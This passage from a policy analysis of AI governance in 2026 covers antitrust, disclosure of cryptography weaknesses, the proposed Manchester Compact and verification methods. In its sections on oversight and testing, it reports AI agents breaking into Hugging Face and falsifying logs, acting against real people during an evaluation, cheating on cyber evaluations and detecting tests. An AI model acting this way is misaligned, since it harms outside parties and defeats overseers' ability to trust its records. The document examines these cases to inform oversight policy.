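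A rough calculation shows why he links the wait to the chip controls. If Chinese developers kept improving at a steady rate while American ones stood still, a 90-day wait would shorten the American lead by about three months. Epoch AI puts that lead at seven months on average, so two waits in a row would use up most of it. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models. But a rule that applied to every new generation would need either chip controls that kept the lead long or a matching rule in China, which the controls make harder to get.

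The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an essay Amodei wrote in June, objected to starting with democracies. It argued that if the risks are as large as he believes, a body with legitimacy beyond one coalition should have the authority to certify or restrict dangerous systems. The institute wanted the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification. This would include the countries that Amodei's second step leaves out, but the United States has opposed even the UN's scientific panel. His order of steps is more practical while that opposition lasts.

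### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Holland & Knight's analysis explains the problem, which arises as follows:

1. A company may delay its own product for any reason. The Sherman Act of 1890 applies once competitors agree with each other to restrain trade.
2. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, without asking whether they did any harm. These include fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output. A promise by rivals to hold back better models could count as restricting output.
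3. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Developers would much prefer this test, but it still gives them no certainty in advance.
4. Good intentions may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because cheap work might be dangerous. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.
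5. A statute on joint research gives some protection to companies that register a shared project, but it covers a pacing agreement only in part.

Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables are therefore in a much better position than companies that promise one another to slow down. But a mutual promise to slow down is what would reassure a developer worried about being overtaken.

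In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, alleging that the companies had illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Three executives endorsed a competitor's essay on the day it appeared, which suggests one, but they endorsed different versions of the idea. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation.

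Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in a footnote to his September essay, which mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that the waiver he sought would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the industry wanted. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, while *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

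Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, found that existing law gave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

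The experts' answer is convincing for sharing test methods or warning each other about incidents. It is less convincing for a joint delay, where guidance would reduce the risk of a government case but would not stop customers from suing. Legislation avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other. That is a good reason to prefer Amodei's November plan to his September one. Legislation would also help abroad, since an American waiver would not protect a developer from European competition authorities.

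### The cryptography findings: who heard first?

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery concerned every country, and in late 2026 the two companies had to decide whom to tell. A joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), said that the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

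A second discovery caused some confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and it is unrelated to the weaknesses described in the joint statement.

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI | Models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption |
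| 2 December | The public | The NSA wanted faster upgrades, and cited private disclosures by AI companies |
| 5 December | The public | Two companies had found weaknesses, but were withholding the methods and exact dates |

The first row comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which adds that Google also briefed the officials, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The other two rows follow the timeline in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

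VandeHei reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did so. Their joint statement mentions no such request, but it cites a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the work was continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

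The US government is the only one the companies named. They consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", which gave American officials a say in when everyone else found out. There is no public sign that the companies or Washington warned any other government before 2 December. The NSA may have secretly told its Five Eyes partners, but that would leave out four G7 countries.

There were good reasons to tell few people. A hint about where the weakness lies could help an attacker, and vague warnings can also do damage, as when Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. But the remedy, moving to post-quantum standards, was already public, and Washington could have urged allies months earlier to speed up that move without revealing any mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years early. A ministry or bank that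 heard in December has lost the time since the summer.

Both companies had also signed the Paris call on 9 November, thereby accepting the value of sharing early signs of serious harm. That wording may not cover a weakness in mathematics, but the case still suggests that in an emergency a developer will turn to its own government first, and that a promise to tell others needs to specify whom to tell and how soon.

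VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the US government already controls some releases while opposing an international body that might do the same. Its allies cannot compare their tests with the NSA's because nobody has described the NSA's procedure to them.

### Regulatory capture and the developers' reply

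David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan an obvious example of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but companies making small custom models cannot. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

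Some critics who want stricter rules are just as suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He did not think the industry should police itself.

Amodei accepts that last point, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His rules would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of Sacks's objection about small models. He also opposes two measures that a company trying to protect itself would normally want: a federal law that stops states from going further, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply.

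These details are better evidence than anyone's account of Amodei's motives, and they make the plan look less like capture than its critics suggest. But Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable when applied to the exemption, because a broad one would let the leading companies decide together how fast to compete, with no legislature setting the terms.

The details of enforcement could still favour large companies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A new competitor could not afford that, and an evaluator with such a contract has a strong reason to keep its client happy. A levy on all frontier developers, scaled to revenue and paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators, would deal with both problems.

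Open-weight models are harder to include in coordination. A rule letting regulators block the release of any sufficiently capable model would most burden developers who publish their weights, because they cannot limit access or fix the model later. Those developers are also the cheapest competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many are Chinese. Anthropic has said it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison. The safety case for testing such models before release is strong, but other governments will accept it more easily from someone who doesn't compete with the models' developers.

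## The Manchester Compact and how compliance could be checked

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his outline for American law, Andy Burnham proposed an agreement that would include China. Britain presides over the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. So far the proposal consists of four principles and a promise of technical standards, with no draft text.

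### What Burnham proposed

Burnham had announced the plan at the UN in September, when he said he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, as Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, quotes him describing Britain as an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. In November he added four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office published:

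1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of the four limits how capable a model may be or specifies when a developer must stop. They require less than the Red Lines campaigners want and are closer to the Paris call.

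Burnham promised that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Inc. Russia, the standards will be voluntary and will cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. AISI does not appear to have published the details by 5 December. The closest thing to a preview is its October post on the technical practices it considered most urgent.

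The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham accepted the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before acting. The summit is twelve months away, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If that gap holds, anyone may be able to download the equivalent of today's best models before the leaders sign an agreement.

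### The letter behind the plan

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend.

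Their main concern was the use of AI to build AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes two stages. In the current stage, agents write code and run experiments while people set the priorities and judge the results. In the second, full recursive self-improvement, no human would need to intervene. Developers have not reached the second stage, but they are delegating more. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost 48 hours of agent work per working day, up from four hours at the start of the year. METR estimated from internal company data that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

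These figures come from the developers or depend on their data. De Zoete and Burnikell also accepted that progress could slow because chips and training data are in short supply, or because the models struggle to interpret ambiguous results.

The evidence that oversight is weakening is stronger, because AISI measured some of it directly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of test runs. When the same model reviewed another model's work for AISI, it missed 19% of the known safety violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified. People cannot easily do this reviewing instead. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 logs that an automated monitor flagged, ai-monitor reported.

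Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An agreement that applied only at release would not cover the period that worries AISI most.

### Who might sign

President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His government rejects global rules, but it has agreed with Britain to use AI to defend critical infrastructure. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi in November. The United States might therefore accept the parts of the Compact about attacks and warnings more readily than common standards for its developers.

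China does not appear to have responded publicly to the Compact. The first guardrail matches Xi's calls for human control. The third would be harder for him to accept if "independent experts" included foreigners with access to Chinese laboratories. China would probably want the fourth to include help for poorer countries, which it has put at the centre of its own AI organisation.

Several other G20 members, including Canada and Germany, have gone further than Burnham by endorsing September's call for compulsory testing before release. But the G20 works by consensus, so Russia also has to agree, and its war in Ukraine has repeatedly held up joint statements on other subjects.

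LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Unlike a G20 text, a treaty could oblige states to admit inspectors, but the United States would have to ratify it.

### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. For now, Britain leaves AI regulation to each sector's regulator. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that this approach works for some problems but that the most powerful models need their own law.

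There is a case for agreeing the Compact before passing a British law. A strict law could lead American companies to release models later in Britain, or irritate the US government, whose signature Burnham most needs. A law written first might also need rewriting to match the Compact.

But the delay weakens his position on independent checks. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release in or shortly before that month. Britain is asking others to guarantee independent testing while its own testers still depend on each company's consent. A short bill giving AISI a right of access would fix that without settling the rest of British AI policy.

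Britain has money and staff to offer. The Associated Press reported that AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

### What outsiders could check

| Guardrail | What a foreign checker could establish | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Whether a developer monitors its agents, how many alerts people read, and whether a shutdown drill works | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tested |
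| Openness | Whether reports arrive on time and agree with what victims and staff describe | Incidents that nobody noticed or that the developer hid |
| Independent checks | Whether named experts got the access they asked for | Models the developer never mentioned |
| Public benefit | Whether the developer guards its weights and restricts dangerous uses | Whether AI is good for the public overall |

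Nobody can certify the first guardrail as Burnham words it, because no method can show that a model will always do what people want. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. A standard could still require particular procedures, such as having people read a minimum share of the most serious alerts. A minimum share of all alerts would work less well, since a developer could meet it by making its monitor less sensitive.

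The second guardrail depends on developers noticing their own incidents. OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to ai-monitor. An incident standard therefore has to give victims, as well as developers, somewhere to report.

Most research on verification concerns a promise that nobody will train a model above a certain size. The Compact is less demanding and contains no such promise. Checking compliance would still require some of the same methods, because checkers have to know who is training frontier models before they can examine anyone's safeguards.

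| Method | Detects | Misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Places where frontier training is possible | Smuggled chips, and what known chips are doing | Size and location of computing, including military sites | Partly in use |
| Inspecting data centres | Differences between declared and actual use | Sites nobody declared | Code, data, weights, customers' work | Visits are possible now; tools that protect secrets are still in development |
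| Reporting large training runs | Honest developers' plans | False or missing reports | Timing and scale of new models | Compulsory in the EU above a threshold |
| Testing by outside experts | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Abilities the model hides, and models nobody submits | Weights, weaknesses, dangerous knowledge | Routine, but by invitation |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Anything the staff do not know | Whatever an employee can see | Some national laws, no international scheme |

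### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in both California's law and China's draft export controls. Each of its chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer gets 40% of that speed. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

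The developer can divide that total among more or fewer chips. The power figures below are based on an assumed draw of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling.

| Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 150 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 15 megawatts |
| 1,000 | Almost 8 years | 1.5 megawatts |

Developers need tens of thousands of chips because none will wait eight years for a model that competitors will overtake in one. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. They use as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes, and need substations and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Epoch AI already uses such images and building permits to estimate the size of large data centres. Very few companies can make the chips, so governments can also count them where they are made.

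*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several techniques that need no cooperation from the suspected country, including satellite images, customs records, energy monitoring and financial intelligence. Governments could start using these immediately, and intelligence services presumably already do.

The count will never be complete. Grunewald and Fist (2025), from two American think tanks, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could finish the training run described above in three weeks, but smuggled chips usually end up scattered among many buyers.

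Chips could make compliance easier to check by reporting their location. In 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach the company's servers. But Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia that July over suspected tracking and "back doors" in its chips. China is unlikely to accept a tracking system run by an American company, so a shared system would need a design that both countries could inspect.

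A count also reveals only what a site could do. The same building can train a new model or answer millions of customers' questions.

### Four ways around a computing threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. After two years at that rate, the run in the example would need only an eighth as much computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 36 days on 10,000 chips. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would extend the rules to more companies and smaller sites.

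A developer could also spread the work over ten sites with 10,000 chips each. The run would still take about 29 days if the connections between the sites caused no delay, and each 15-megawatt site would look like an ordinary data centre. Chips normally have to exchange results constantly, which makes distant sites impractical. *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reduced that traffic by a factor of about 500 in a small experiment. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. That run used less than a thousandth of the computing in the example, so it does not show that the method works as well at the frontier. Splitting a run also would not hide the purchase of 100,000 chips.

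Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them legally, can skip the original training run and adapt the model with a tiny fraction of the computing. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Distillation also reduces the computing needed. Counting chips is therefore much better at detecting who creates a new frontier model than who has one.

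Finally, a developer can use more computing power when running the model. The AI Security Institute found that giving agents more computing power during tests changed how capable they appeared and which tasks they could solve. A model trained below the threshold could therefore reach a dangerous level of capability later, on the same chips.

OpenAI has proposed measuring ability more directly with perplexity, an index of how well a model predicts text. This would take account of better algorithms. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published scores also use its own internal code, so nobody else can reproduce them. A neutral tester with a secret collection of text could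 solve that problem, but would have to keep the collection out of everyone's training data.

### Inspecting a data centre without stealing its secrets

Satellite images cannot show which model a data centre is training. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the weights.
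2. The developer keeps a record of its training run, including the data and the program.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer shows that its training record accounts for those fingerprints, and inspectors repeat small parts of the run to confirm it.

The sample can be quite small. If 1% of a country's declared chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This assumes that inspectors can choose from every chip and that nobody has tampered with the records. Sampling declared chips would miss a warehouse of undeclared ones, so inspections need the chip count as well.

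Repeating part of a run would expose valuable code and data. To limit this, the work could be done inside the developer's own building, on a computer that both sides have examined, with only the result allowed to leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a simpler precedent by letting a state under inspection cover sensitive equipment. Any member may also demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The right to inspect may deter cheating, but governments are reluctant to use it.

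In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent approaches: security features inside chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people. They thought states could eventually combine these so that one failure would not ruin the system. But nobody had yet built many of the devices or properly tested them against attack. Inspectors could visit sites and interview staff by November 2027, but it would be optimistic to expect China and the United States to trust a monitoring chip by then.

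### Reports that someone can compare with the electricity bill

Reporting is the cheapest method, and much of the legal groundwork exists. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will reach 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of the 100,000 chips in the example. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

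The Californian and Chinese rules use 10²⁶ for different purposes, but the shared number would be a convenient starting point for a G20 standard on declaring large training runs. The standard should also cover models that companies keep for internal use.

Checkers could compare a declaration with physical evidence. The run on 100,000 chips would use about 104 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If a site used that much in a month and the developer declared a run only a tenth as large, it would have to explain the other 90%. The developer might have used that electricity to serve customers, for example, and could offer its usage records as evidence. The records would reveal commercial information, but far less than the model's weights would.

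### Testers who need an invitation

Outside tests come closest to Burnham's third guardrail. AISI examines American models before release and has also tested some companies' internal monitors. In July, AISI and its American counterpart assessed the cyber abilities of China's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Kimi K3's weights are public, but a Chinese institute has no access to the weights of Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. A fair agreement would have to address this imbalance, and American companies would object strongly.

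A test can also give the wrong result. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test. Testers can partly compensate by using realistic tasks and reading logs from actual use. They also need to know that the model they examined is the one the company runs. A fingerprint of the weights, like the one in Shavit's scheme, could confirm this without revealing the weights.

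The tests themselves carry risks. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident and has since changed its security. An international scheme that gave twenty governments their own copies of a dangerous model would multiply both this risk and the risk of theft. The scheme would be safer if it sent testers to the model, under rules that let them publish their conclusions but not their attack methods.

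Independence also depends on who employs the testers and advisers. When the chair of ARIA, a public research agency, took a senior job at Anthropic, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government how it would handle conflicts of interest. Expertise in frontier AI is scarce, so most countries will face the same question.

### Protecting people who report a breach

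An employee may know about a secret training run that satellites cannot detect. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs and details of Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme. Israel jailed him for 18 years. Few people will take such a risk, so an agreement that relies on insiders has to protect them.

EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California bars large developers from punishing safety staff who warn of catastrophic danger. Neither law protects an engineer in Beijing, who could face espionage charges for telling a foreign inspector about a hidden data centre. The G20 could ask each member to protect people who report breaches to its own authorities, but this would do little if the government itself had ordered the breach. Protecting people who report to an international body would need a treaty and probably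 an offer of asylum.

Automation will also reduce the number of possible witnesses, because fewer employees will understand what a company is building if agents do most of the work on a new model. AI companies could keep permanent logs of their agents' instructions for auditors to read. OpenAI's agents falsified their logs during the Hugging Face break-in, so someone would have to make sure that agents could not change these records.

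### A draft treaty with numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, has published one of the most detailed drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

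| Subject | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed under monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations |
| Groups of chips | Must be in monitored sites if they exceed the power of 16 H100s |

The ban would start at about a twentieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train new ones with that much computing.

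The worked example helps explain the limit on chips. Sixteen H100s at 40% use would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group too small to have to register could hardly break the ban by itself. But it could pass 10²² operations in 18 days and escape the monitoring of smaller runs. Sixteen chips cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would cover many universities and ordinary companies.

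Better algorithms would gradually make even this limit ineffective. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then in about four and a half years 10²⁴ operations will be enough to do what takes 10²⁶ today. If AI doubled the speed of that progress, the wait would be a little over two years. Scher and colleagues therefore also wanted to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. That ban would be the hardest part to check, because a few people with a small computer can test an idea, and inspectors cannot easily distinguish dangerous research from work that makes AI cheaper for everyone.

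The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. Burnham is asking much less of governments, and he has a summit at which they could adopt his plan. But his four guardrails include no number that an inspector could check. AISI could set several in its standards without limiting anyone's research: the size at which developers must declare a training run, a deadline for reporting an incident, and a minimum period for outside testers to examine a model before its developer uses it to build the next one.
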